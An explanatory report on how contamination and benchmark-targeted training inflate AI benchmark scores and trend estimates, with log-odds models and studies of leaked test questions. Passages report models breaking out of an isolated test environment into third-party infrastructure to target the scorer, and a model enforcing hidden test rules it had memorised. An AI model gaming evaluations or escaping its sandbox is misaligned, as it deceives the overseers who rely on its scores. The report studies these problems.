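# Rates of AI progress on contamination-resistant benchmarks compared with public benchmarks

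## Kinds of test, and how leaked questions can distort a trend

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same benchmark to many models to compare them, and they measure the pace of progress by how fast the best score rises as developers release new models. The benchmarks in this report test large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on mathematics, science, programming and abstract puzzles. Most are public, meaning anyone can download the questions and usually the answers.

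Developers train language models on text from the internet, so benchmarks published online can end up in the training data. A model trained on a question and its answer can answer correctly from memory, without the skill the question was meant to test. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data.

Benchmark builders have responded with contamination-resistant tests. Some write new questions after the models' training has ended, some never publish their questions, and some withhold part of a benchmark from a developer that can see the rest. If the best scores rise more slowly on these tests than on public ones, part of the apparent progress on public tests comes from leaked questions. If they rise just as fast from a lower starting point, the progress is real, but public scores are some months ahead of actual ability.

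### What test owners hide, and from whom

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training cutoff, the date after which its developer added nothing to its training data.

| Kind of test | What the owner hides | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | Nothing, or the answers only | No one | Not at all |
| Rolling test | Nothing permanently; new questions keep arriving | Models with an earlier training cutoff | Until developers train new models on later data |
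| Private test | All questions and answers | Everyone else, model providers included | As long as the owner keeps the secret |
| Semi-private test | All questions and answers | The public; providers receive the questions during grading | Until a provider stores the questions and trains on them, if one ever does |
| Held-out set | Part of a benchmark, sometimes only its solutions | A developer that can see the rest | As long as both sides keep to their agreement |

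Public tests differ in how exposed they are. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) sorts benchmarks by access and has a separate category for those with public questions but private answers. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls withholding the answers label protection and cites GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tasks. Other test builders include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test in their training data and filter it out. Chen and colleagues point out that the marker doesn't stop a developer who wants a higher score from training on the test.

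A rolling test relies on dates instead of secrecy. The maintainers of LiveBench, a general test of mathematics, coding, reasoning and language, replace about a sixth of its questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest. They also publish each new batch a month late, so a sixth of the test is always private, according to *LiveBench* (2024). A model with a training cutoff in March cannot have memorised a competition problem from May, but it may well have memorised the five-sixths of the test that were already online. A score on a rolling test is therefore uncontaminated only for questions newer than the model's training cutoff.

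Private and semi-private tests are distinguished because the leading models run on their providers' servers. To grade such a model, an examiner has to send it every question in full through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over a network. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test. Students forget most of the questions, whereas a provider can log them all and later train on them, accidentally or deliberately.

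ARC-AGI has both a semi-private and a private test set. Its puzzles, created by François Chollet, require the solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the semi-private set as carrying "some risk of leakage" and the private set as free of it, at least in theory. The private set is used only for competition entries, which have twelve hours to solve 120 puzzles on isolated offline machines (*Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, 2026), so a commercial model that needs its provider's data centre cannot enter. The trend in the best score therefore comes from semi-private questions on ARC-AGI, and on any other test where examiners reach the strongest models through an API, even if people loosely call the test private.

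A held-out set is hidden from one particular company. FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, is a benchmark of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch AI cannot share OpenAI's problems with other developers without permission, so the benchmark is largely open to OpenAI but closed to its competitors. Having only the statements still helps, because a developer could have its own mathematicians work on the problems, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did.

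Private tests are also harder to trust, because outsiders cannot check them for errors or for bias towards a paying client. Truong and colleagues propose that owners hide the content (questions, answer keys, scoring thresholds) and publish the design (what the test measures and the evidence that it does so). *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical proposal that owners publish questions in an encoded form that a model can answer from but cannot learn from. The paper reserves the term "contamination-resistant" for such encoded sets. The term more commonly covers the rolling, private, semi-private and held-out tests above, which are protected by time or secrecy.

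### Leaked questions and training aimed at a test

Hiding the questions stops contamination but not benchmark-targeted training, in which a developer trains or tunes a model towards a benchmark's style or task type without using its actual questions. The developer might generate thousands of similar problems, train the model to use the expected answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and benchmark-targeted training by its popular name, "benchmaxxing", and describes a symptom of each. A model that writes out test questions and answers word for word, when none of that text was in its input, must have trained on them, and some models released in 2026 do this for most of a test. A model that has had benchmark-targeted training scores high on the familiar test but lower on reworded or newly written versions.

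A model reciting a test question is close to proof of contamination, although a model may have trained on a test and never recite it. A drop in score when questions are reworded or given new numbers shows that the original score was inflated. It is weaker evidence of contamination, because drilling could cause the same drop as memorising leaked answers.

ARC-AGI is the clearest case of how training on similar puzzles can undermine a secret test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the procedure. A developer has a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats. With millions of puzzles, the training set covers the range of possible puzzles so densely that few private ones are truly new to the model, even though none has leaked. The foundation believes this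 has happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

The published evidence is a single observation. Examiners gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but its reasoning used green for 3 and magenta for 6, which matches the colour code of the ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model, but they cannot tell whether this was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped. The colour code belongs to the public part of ARC-AGI, so the observation is about as consistent with ordinary exposure to the public puzzles as with deliberate training on them.

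*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses "contamination" in a wider sense and distinguishes five routes by which something correlated with the answer can reach a model. The training data may contain the question itself. It may contain the document the question was based on, such as a published medical case report used to write a private clinical test. It may record the outcome that a forecasting question asks about. The questions may be new but follow a pattern the model has learned through benchmark-targeted training. Or the model may find the answer during the test, on the web or in files the examiner left accessible. The paper's central claim is that a private test set closes only the first route, the leaked question.

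A rolling test does better on sources and outcomes, as long as the examiner builds the questions from material newer than the models. It doesn't prevent new questions from following familiar patterns, which Angulo and colleagues call "new item, old template". It also doesn't stop a model from looking up the answers. The main defence against that is cutting off network access, but even that can fail. In July 2026, models under test for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into third-party infrastructure. The operator first reported that they had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that they were targeting the scorer.

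Training on a million ARC-like puzzles makes a model better at ARC-like puzzles, which is enough for anyone who only wants those puzzles solved. But most people read a benchmark trend as a sign of general ability, and the higher score can mislead them. Angulo and colleagues accordingly treat the familiar pattern as a change in what the score measures. Such training raises scores on the secret questions as well as the public ones, so comparing public with private scores can expose leaks but will largely miss the effect of the training.

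### Why trends belong in log-odds

The trend slope is the rate at which the best score rises with model release date. Percentage points a year is a poor unit for it because scores cannot pass 100%. A best score that rose from 30% to 60% in one year cannot rise another 30 points once it reaches 85%, however fast the models improve. Comparing a public test at 85% with a private one at 50% in percentage points would therefore almost guarantee that the private trend looks steeper.

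Log-odds remove the ceiling. For a score p, written as a fraction, they are the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall:

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39 and 80% has +1.39. Going from 90% to 99% is a gain of 2.4 log-odds, the same as going from 25% to 79%, which fits the intuition that cutting errors from ten in a hundred to one in a hundred is a large step.

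The choice has a theoretical basis as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit a single formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In their formula the score is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how tightly the difficulties of its questions cluster. Taking log-odds of both sides leaves

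L = α(C − D)

so a steady rise in capability appears as a straight line. Ho and colleagues did find a roughly steady rise among the best models, of 0.55 capability units a year (with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67), although their method builds in no assumption about time.

The formula also shows why comparing the trends of two tests can mislead. The slope in log-odds is α times the growth of capability, and α depends on the test. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, a benchmark with an α of 2.7 gains about 1.5 log-odds a year and one with an α of 2 gains 1.1. A private test whose questions range more widely in difficulty, and so has a lower α, will therefore show a flatter trend than its public counterpart even if no questions have leaked.

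Scores also need correcting for guessing and for faulty questions. Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options, so a raw score of 40% is only 20% of the way from guessing to perfection. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds with a method like that of Ho and colleagues, rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Faulty questions put the true ceiling below 100%. Suppose a tenth of the answer keys are wrong. A model scoring 88% then has log-odds of 2.0 measured against 100%, but 3.8 against the real ceiling of 90%, so its trend will seem to stall as it nears the highest score it can legitimately get. Faults on this scale do occur. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. A model that has memorised a public answer key also gets credit for the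 key's wrong answers, so it can score above the ceiling that limits an uncontaminated model.

Log-odds are noisy at the extremes. On a test of 120 questions, going from 60 correct answers to 61 adds 0.03 log-odds, while going from two errors to one adds 0.70, nearly half a year's progress at 1.5 log-odds a year. Ho and colleagues have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Few models score well on the newest benchmarks, so most data points lie on the flat part of the curve and the fitted difficulty is probably too high. Comparing slopes is most reliable while scores on both tests are between about 10% and 90%.

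### What inflation does to a trend

Let t be the release date of the best model, in years from some starting point. Suppose that the best score on a contamination-resistant test, in log-odds, follows a straight line, and that the public test has the same questions in all respects except exposure:

resistant test: G(t) = a + r·t

public test: P(t) = a + r·t + b(t)

Here a is the starting level, r is the trend slope, and b(t) is how much more contamination and benchmark-targeted training inflate scores on the public test than on the resistant test. Benchmark-targeted training that raises both scores equally is already included in r.

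The slope of the public trend is r plus the rate at which the inflation b changes. The public trend is therefore parallel to the resistant trend if b is constant, steeper if b grows, and flatter if b shrinks. A badly contaminated benchmark can still give the right rate of progress, provided that it is equally contaminated for every generation of models. The resistant test reaches a given level after the public test, with a lag of b/r, because a + r(t + b/r) equals a + r·t + b.

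Numbers make this easier to see. Let the best score on the resistant test start at 20% and grow by 1.5 log-odds a year.

| Test | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Slope in log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination-resistant | 20% | 53% | 83% | 1.5 |
| Public, constant inflation of 0.6 | 31% | 67% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Public, inflation growing from zero by 0.6 a year | 20% | 67% | 94% | 2.1 |
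| Public, inflation shrinking from 0.6 by 0.3 a year | 31% | 60% | 83% | 1.2 |
| Public, a fixed fifth of the answers leaked | 36% | 62% | 87% | 1.2 (average) |

With constant inflation of 0.6, the lag is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4 years (just under five months). The two slopes are identical in log-odds but differ in percentage points. The resistant test gains 33 points in the first year and 31 in the second, while the public test gains 36 and then 23. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that progress on the public test had slowed sharply and that the resistant test was catching up, but both apparent trends are artefacts of the 100% ceiling.

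Growing inflation is more misleading. The public slope is now 2.1, which is 40% too steep, and the lag widens with time. Scores on the public test pass 53% after 0.71 years, compared with one year on the resistant test, and 83% after 1.43 years, compared with two. But the gap in points narrows from 14 to 11 between the first year and the second, even as the inflation doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, so someone watching that gap would wrongly conclude that contamination was fading.

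Score inflation probably grows in the first years after a public benchmark's release. Models already available at that point trained before the test existed, so leaked questions did not inflate their scores, but each later generation trains on an internet that contains more copies of the test. Analysts tend to draw their first trend lines through these models. Once new models have all trained on the test to about the same degree, inflation can level off, and the public trend then runs parallel to the true one but some months ahead of it.

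A constant leak, moreover, is not the same as constant inflation. Suppose that a share f of the answers has leaked, that models always get those questions right, and that they answer the rest with their honest score p. The public score is then f + (1 − f)p, and a few lines of algebra give the inflation as

b = ln( 1 + f / ((1 − f)·p) )

which falls as p rises, because a strong model would have answered many of the leaked questions anyway. With a fifth of the answers leaked throughout, inflation shrinks from 0.81 at the start to 0.26 after two years, and the public trend comes out flatter than the true one. To hold inflation at 0.6 over the same period the leaked share would have to rise from 14% to 41%. Benchmark-targeted training is more likely to behave as a constant, since it helps a little on every question of the type. The direction in which inflation bends a public trend depends, then,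 on which cause is at work, and nobody can assume it in advance.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that indicates the size of b. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, either on 15,000 clean examples or on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. The average score on those six benchmarks was 42.5% after clean training and 53.3% after contaminated training. The difference is 0.43 log-odds, fairly close to the 0.6 above. At a slope of 1.5 log-odds per year, it would make a contaminated model appear three or four months more advanced than it is.

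Contamination raised the score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 22% to 40%, but the score on the easier AMC stayed at 77.5%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2% and beat the contaminated model. The test questions had far more weight in this experiment than a stray web page would have in the training of a large model, so 0.43 is better read as the effect of heavy exposure than as a typical value.

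### Harder questions and anchor models

The model so far assumes that the two tests are equally hard, but they rarely are. If the resistant test is harder by an amount d in log-odds, its line becomes a − d + r·t, and the observed gap between the tests is b(t) + d. Scores from a single date can't separate the two terms. An AI model that scores 70% on a public test and 50% on a new private one may have memorised part of the public test, or the new questions may be harder.

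ARC-AGI-3, which puts the model into small interactive games without instructions, shows that d can be large by design. The foundation made the 25 public games easier for both humans and machines, and built the other 110 to be harder and to use different mechanics. Even a clean model would score lower on the private games, so a lower score there is not evidence of a leak. Truong and colleagues cite a case more suggestive of a leak, in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, memorisation is the natural explanation. But the result covers one model at one time, so it does not show whether later models improved more slowly on fresh problems.

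If neither test changes, d is constant, so subtracting last year's gap from this year's cancels d and leaves only the change in b. A series of models scored on both tests is therefore much more informative than a single large drop. The subtraction is valid only if the two tests have similar values of α. In the earlier illustration, with slopes of 1.5 and 1.1, the gap would widen by 0.4 log-odds a year with no inflation.

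On a rolling test d changes at every refill, and the owner of a private test may also add or correct questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues object to constantly updated benchmarks because the changes make progress over time hard to track. The standard solution comes from educational testing, where examiners put two tests on one scale by having the same candidates take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies this method, which it calls common-person linking, to language models. It splits a large pool of questions into subsets, has every model answer all of them, and shifts each subset's scale until the models' estimated abilities match across subsets. Human candidates can rarely answer every question in a pool, but a model can answer them all if the budget allows.

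Suppose two older models, the anchors, score 40% and 60% on last year's questions and 30% and 49% on this year's. Each has fallen by about 0.44 in log-odds. The models have not changed, so the new questions are harder by that amount. A new model that scores 62% on this year's questions (0.49 in log-odds) would have scored about 72% (0.93) on last year's, so its place on the trend line is 72%. Two anchors of different ability also provide a check on α. If the distance between them in log-odds had shrunk, the new questions would be more widely spread in difficulty, and a simple shift would not be enough.

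The method depends on the choice of anchors. If last year's questions had leaked into the anchors' training data, their scores on those questions would have been inflated, and part of their fall of 0.44 would come from losing that inflation. The examiner would attribute the whole fall to harder questions and add the same amount to the new model's score, putting the inflation back into a series that was supposed to be free of it. Safe anchors are models whose training cutoff came before either batch was published. LiveBench is a modest example. Over its first two updates, the models present in every version lost about 1.2% on average, which its maintainers attribute to harder questions. That explanation is plausible, because the maintainers were replacing the easiest tasks and because models that were on the leaderboard from the start cannot have trained on LiveBench itself, though some may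 have seen the older competition problems behind its questions.

Anchor models that are stronger in some subjects than others cause a different error. Ho and colleagues reduce each model to one number, but in their results Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. If Claude models were the only anchors, an update that added programming questions would look easier than it was. Using several anchors from different developers reduces this error. Keeping them available takes money and effort, and LiveBench's maintainers cap their leaderboard at 40 to 50 models, with about two versions of each family, so the oldest models drop out. The first and latest versions of the test may then have no model in common, and an examiner has to link them through the versions between, which adds some error at each step.

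## Rewritten copies of public tests and searches for leaked answers

Estimating the inflation term b(t) in the model above requires more than public scores. Researchers can write new questions for a benchmark's task, or keep the original questions and examine or deliberately change the models' training.

### New photographs for old image tests

The rewriting method is older than the current language models. By the late 2010s, image recognition researchers had spent about a decade competing on the same test pictures from CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Many suspected that years of tuning had fitted the models to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected and labelled new pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models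 on them. Scores were 3 to 15 points lower than on the original pictures for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

The models nevertheless kept almost the same order, and their scores on the new pictures lay close to a straight line against their old scores:

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

The transfer slope is the number of extra points a model scores on the new test for each extra point it scores on the old one. It is 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. On the fitted line for CIFAR-10, a model that scores 90% on the old pictures scores 79.4% on the new ones, a drop of 10.6 points, while a model that scores 95% drops only 7.1 points. If tuning to the old pictures had caused the drop, the best models should have lost the most, because they had gone through the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the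 new pictures were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

The transfer slope links the trends of the two tests. Write P(t) for the best old score at time t, β for the transfer slope and c for the constant, so that the best new score is N(t) = β·P(t) + c. The constant does not change with time, so

trend on the new test = β × trend on the public test

If the best ImageNet score rises by two points a year, the best score on the new photographs should rise by about 2.2. For CIFAR-10, a rise of two points a year would correspond to 3.4 on the new test. Scores can therefore be a dozen points lower on a new test and still rise as fast as scores on the public one, or faster.

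This multiplication assumes that later models stay on the line fitted to earlier ones. A more general version adds each new model's signed distance from the line, e(t), so the trend on the new test is β times the public trend plus the rate at which e changes. If newer models fall further and further below the line, e decreases, as it would if public scores were increasingly inflated.

Transfer slopes in percentage points also have the ceiling problem from the previous section, which makes progress on the harder test look relatively faster. Going from 70% to 80% on the old ImageNet pictures is a gain of 0.54 log-odds. The fitted line gives 57.5% and 68.6% on the new pictures, a gain of 0.48, so the transfer slope in log-odds is about 0.89. Between 90% and 95% on CIFAR-10, the slope is about 0.84. The trend in log-odds was therefore roughly 10 to 15% flatter on the new pictures than on the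 old ones. A small increase in score inflation over time could explain this, and so could a wider spread of difficulty among the new pictures (α in the earlier formula).

Part of the extra difficulty came from how the new test was built. Recht and colleagues matched old and new ImageNet pictures by how often human annotators had agreed with the label. They estimated this rate from only a handful of annotators per picture, so some pictures seemed clearer than they were, and the new test ended up with harder pictures. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for this and explained all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy. A careful attempt to copy a test's difficulty can therefore miss by several points, which matters for all the rewritten tests discussed below.

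### School arithmetic, rewritten

GSM8K is a public set of word problems that a good primary-school pupil can solve in a few steps, and developers reported scores on it for nearly every language model of the early 2020s. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of over a thousand new problems in the same style, without help from language models. They checked that GSM1k matched GSM8K in the share of problems that humans solved, the number of steps and the size of the answers. They kept the new problems private to prevent them from leaking too.

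Some models lost as much as 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the published version. In some families, nearly every size of model did worse on the new problems, and Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models stood out most in the first version. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more on GSM1k, and this explained about a third of the variation in the models' rankings. Memorised questions are a natural explanation for that link, but the other two-thirds must have other causes, including noise and training aimed at the benchmark.

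The trend in the best score among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have had almost the same slope on GSM8K and GSM1k, because those models' GSM8K scores were barely inflated. The trend among small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could have differed considerably between the two tests. But the strongest models' small drop on GSM1k is weak evidence that no answers leaked, because they were already close to the maximum score on GSM8K, where a few faulty questions or careless mistakes matter more than a few memorised answers.

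### Giving every model the same practice

Rewriting a test, like keeping it secret, does little to reveal whether a model has practiced the task itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave all the models this practice instead of trying to find models without it.

A study tested more than 50 open-weight models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and university subjects, and compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it. Newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant examples, which did not include the test questions, and ran the tests again. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models no longer had a significant lead over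 older ones trained with equal computing power.

In the inflation model, b grew between the two generations because the newer models had apparently already received much of the practice that the older ones lacked. The study compared models at equal computing power, so its result applies only to the gains usually credited to better recipes, which may have been mostly practice on the task. Larger training runs still produced better models after the adjustment, so the study doesn't show that progress on these tests was an illusion.

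The same experiment is also relevant to emergence, the claim that some abilities appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these jumps smoothed out as they trained models on the task, because smaller models also began to succeed. A sudden rise in public benchmark scores may therefore mark when developers began to train for that kind of question.

In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks before scoring them. Model rankings that had conflicted across benchmarks then largely matched. Unequal prior practice on the tests could explain the original conflicts, but so could differences in how well models handle an unfamiliar answer format, which fine-tuning also removes. The procedure requires access to a model's parameters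 or a fine-tuning service, so outside examiners cannot apply it to most of the strongest commercial models, which determine the trend in the best score.

### Training on the test sets deliberately

Later experiments put the test questions themselves into the training data. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French-English models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). They chose web pages for the quality of their language, whereas many developers prefer educational pages. The first versions scored lower than comparable models on benchmarks, although another language model judged their writing to be better. Adding more examples in question-and-answer form, including the official practice sets of some benchmarks, brought no significant improvement, so the kind of practice used in the previous experiment evidently does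 not help in every amount and mixture.

Godey and colleagues then continued the training on data mixed with the benchmarks' test sets. The contaminated models, named Garlic, reached competitive scores and wrote moderately worse text. They also scored competitively on benchmarks that the researchers had left out of this last stage. A test left out of a model's training data is thus not necessarily a clean control for one that was included. If training on leaked questions also teaches the model how to handle multiple-choice questions in general, scores rise on both tests, and the difference between them understates the total inflation.

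Even when test sets made up 75% of the data in this stage, the contaminated models beat other open models by only a modest margin. Adding test questions at the end of training does not automatically produce a perfect score, at least at this scale and with this method.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained very small, old language models, all under 250 million parameters, for many rounds on the test sets of HELM-lite, a collection of ten benchmarks. The models got perfect or near-perfect scores on some tests, but this did not carry over to tests left out of training. One with 69 million parameters, trained on nine of the ten, scored 88.5% on MMLU, where the best model on the public leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 80.9%. It scored 93.5% on competition mathematics, against 92% for the leader, and zero on OpenBookQA,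 the test left out. T5-small, another of the small models, averaged 87.9% on tests it had trained on and 5.3% on the one withheld.

Blind guessing on OpenBookQA's four options would score 25%, so the model that scored zero was probably not producing answers in the expected form. These tiny models had little general ability for training on benchmark questions to bring out, while Gaperon's models had trained on trillions of tokens and may have needed only to learn the question format to use what they already knew. If so, training on some tests should raise scores on unseen tests more in models with greater underlying ability. Comparing seen with unseen tests would then detect memorisation well in weak models but less well in strong ones.

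Gaperon also describes how score inflation could grow unintentionally. Developers use classifiers to pick the best pages from web crawls, and Godey and colleagues found that these classifiers tend to rate leaked benchmark questions very highly. Exam questions with clean explanations look like good educational text. If a filter keeps only the top-rated tenth of a crawl, and that tenth includes every page of leaked questions, those pages become ten times as large a share of the training data. As developers filter more strictly, each generation of models could therefore train on more of the tests than the last, even if the number of copies online stayed the same.

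### Models that recite the test

Those experiments used a known amount of contamination. Developers keep the data from commercial training runs secret, so researchers have to look for traces of contamination in the finished model. The most direct search so far is *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which examines base models. These have completed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, but have not yet been taught to follow instructions.

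The probe gives a base model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark. The researchers disable the usual signals that end the model's output, so that it keeps writing after it answers. It then continues with more questions in the same format, which an uncontaminated model makes up and a contaminated model reproduces from the test set, sometimes in their original order. The researchers count a question as leaked only if the model reproduces the whole question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, none of which were in its input. They allow differences in capitalization and spacing, but not paraphrases.

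The researchers ran the probe on four base models from Chinese companies and 20 benchmarks. After one HumanEval problem, a short programming exercise, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. The four models differed enormously:

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
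|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

MiMo's leaks were mostly from HumanEval. ERNIE's also covered 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. None of the four models produced a match under this strict rule on HellaSwag, PIQA or a 500-problem mathematics test. This kind of probe can't rule out leaks, however, and the models did write out some of the questions from those tests without the matching options or answer.

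The last column of the table, the Anti-Hack score, drops ERNIE from first place to last. The correction is harsh because it treats every leaked question as one the model would otherwise have got wrong. It also penalises models for WinoGrande, whose questions come in near-identical pairs, so a model shown one can write the other without having seen it. All four models "leaked" 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, which accounts for over a third of the small drops in DeepSeek's and Tencent's scores.

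A gentler correction leaves the leaked questions out and scores the model on the rest. The published figures allow this calculation for ERNIE:

| Benchmark | Leaked | Ordinary score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% |
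| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9% | 80.6% | about 86.5% |

After this correction, ERNIE's average across all 20 benchmarks falls by only about one point, to 84, and the model stays in first place. The correction is probably too small, since the remaining questions may also have leaked without the probe detecting it. ERNIE's true inflation on these benchmarks is somewhere between one point and 16.6 points, a range too wide to determine which of the four models is best.

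GPQA gives the most useful estimate, because a large share of its questions did not turn up in the probe, and ERNIE scored 50% on those, in line with the other three models' scores on the whole test (48 to 51%). If those questions are clean and as hard as the leaked ones, contamination added nine points, or 0.36 log-odds, to ERNIE's score on the whole test. That is close to the 0.43 from the fine-tuning experiment in the previous section. At 1.5 log-odds of progress a year, a gain of 0.36 would make ERNIE look about three months more advanced than it is.

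ERNIE could recite 155 GPQA questions with their correct answers, but it answered only 118 of them (76%) correctly in the ordinary test. A model that has memorised a question and its answer as part of a sequence may not recall the answer when the question appears alone. The earlier calculation with a fixed share of leaked answers wrongly assumed that a model always gets a leaked question right.

### Altered coding tasks and hidden rules

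The other half of the study covers finished models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing and running programs. The evidence comes from two investigations that the researchers repeated. One is MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (October 2026), which takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames. MaxxBench also updates the reference solutions and automatic checks to match. An agent that can do the original task should usually be able to do the altered one.

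When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. In log-odds, the drops are 0.63 and 0.89. If they consist entirely of inflation, they equal about five and seven months of progress at 1.5 log-odds a year.

The drops may not measure contamination alone, because an altered task can be harder than the original, for instance when the new requirement conflicts with a common convention. The comparison includes no model known to be free of exposure, so it cannot measure this extra difficulty. The extra difficulty should affect both models about equally, so the difference between their drops, 0.26 log-odds, would mostly reflect additional inflation in Kimi's score. But with 89 tasks and only two to four attempts at each, the sampling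 error on this difference is about 0.3, which is too large to conclude that one developer tuned harder than the other. The figures also cannot be used to distinguish memorised solutions from training on similar tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier contamination in SWE-bench Verified, another widely used coding benchmark, so leaks of this kind would not be new.

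The second investigation looks at what the agent writes while working. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks and checks the results with tests hidden from the agent. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a November 2026 technical report that was not peer reviewed, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 stated rules from those tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the rule.

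*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the search on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a language model as judge. K3.1 Pro stated at least one hidden rule on nine of 63 tasks (14.3%) and K3 on one (1.6%). When the researchers began the models' reasoning with a request to list the instructions they had received, the rates rose to 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) for K3.1 Pro and six (9.1%) for K3.

One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, with no limits given for how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed the same ranges that the hidden tests check for all four voices. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a musically trained model might guess conventional ranges. A task about measuring radioactivity in food provides stronger evidence. The model considered an extra correction step but rejected it because of a prohibition that appeared nowhere in the task,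 despite its own doubts about the physics. It then submitted a value that the hidden test accepts.

### Growth over time or differences between developers

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* claims that contamination worsened within a month. Its base-model results cannot support this, since they cover only one model from each of four developers. HumanEval and GSM8K both date from 2021, so all four companies had about five years in which copies could reach their data. Yet their leak rates on HumanEval range from 6.7% to 96.3%, so how each company collects and filters its data evidently matters far more than how long a test has been online. GSM1k showed the same pattern two years earlier, with large score drops in some model families and almost none in others.

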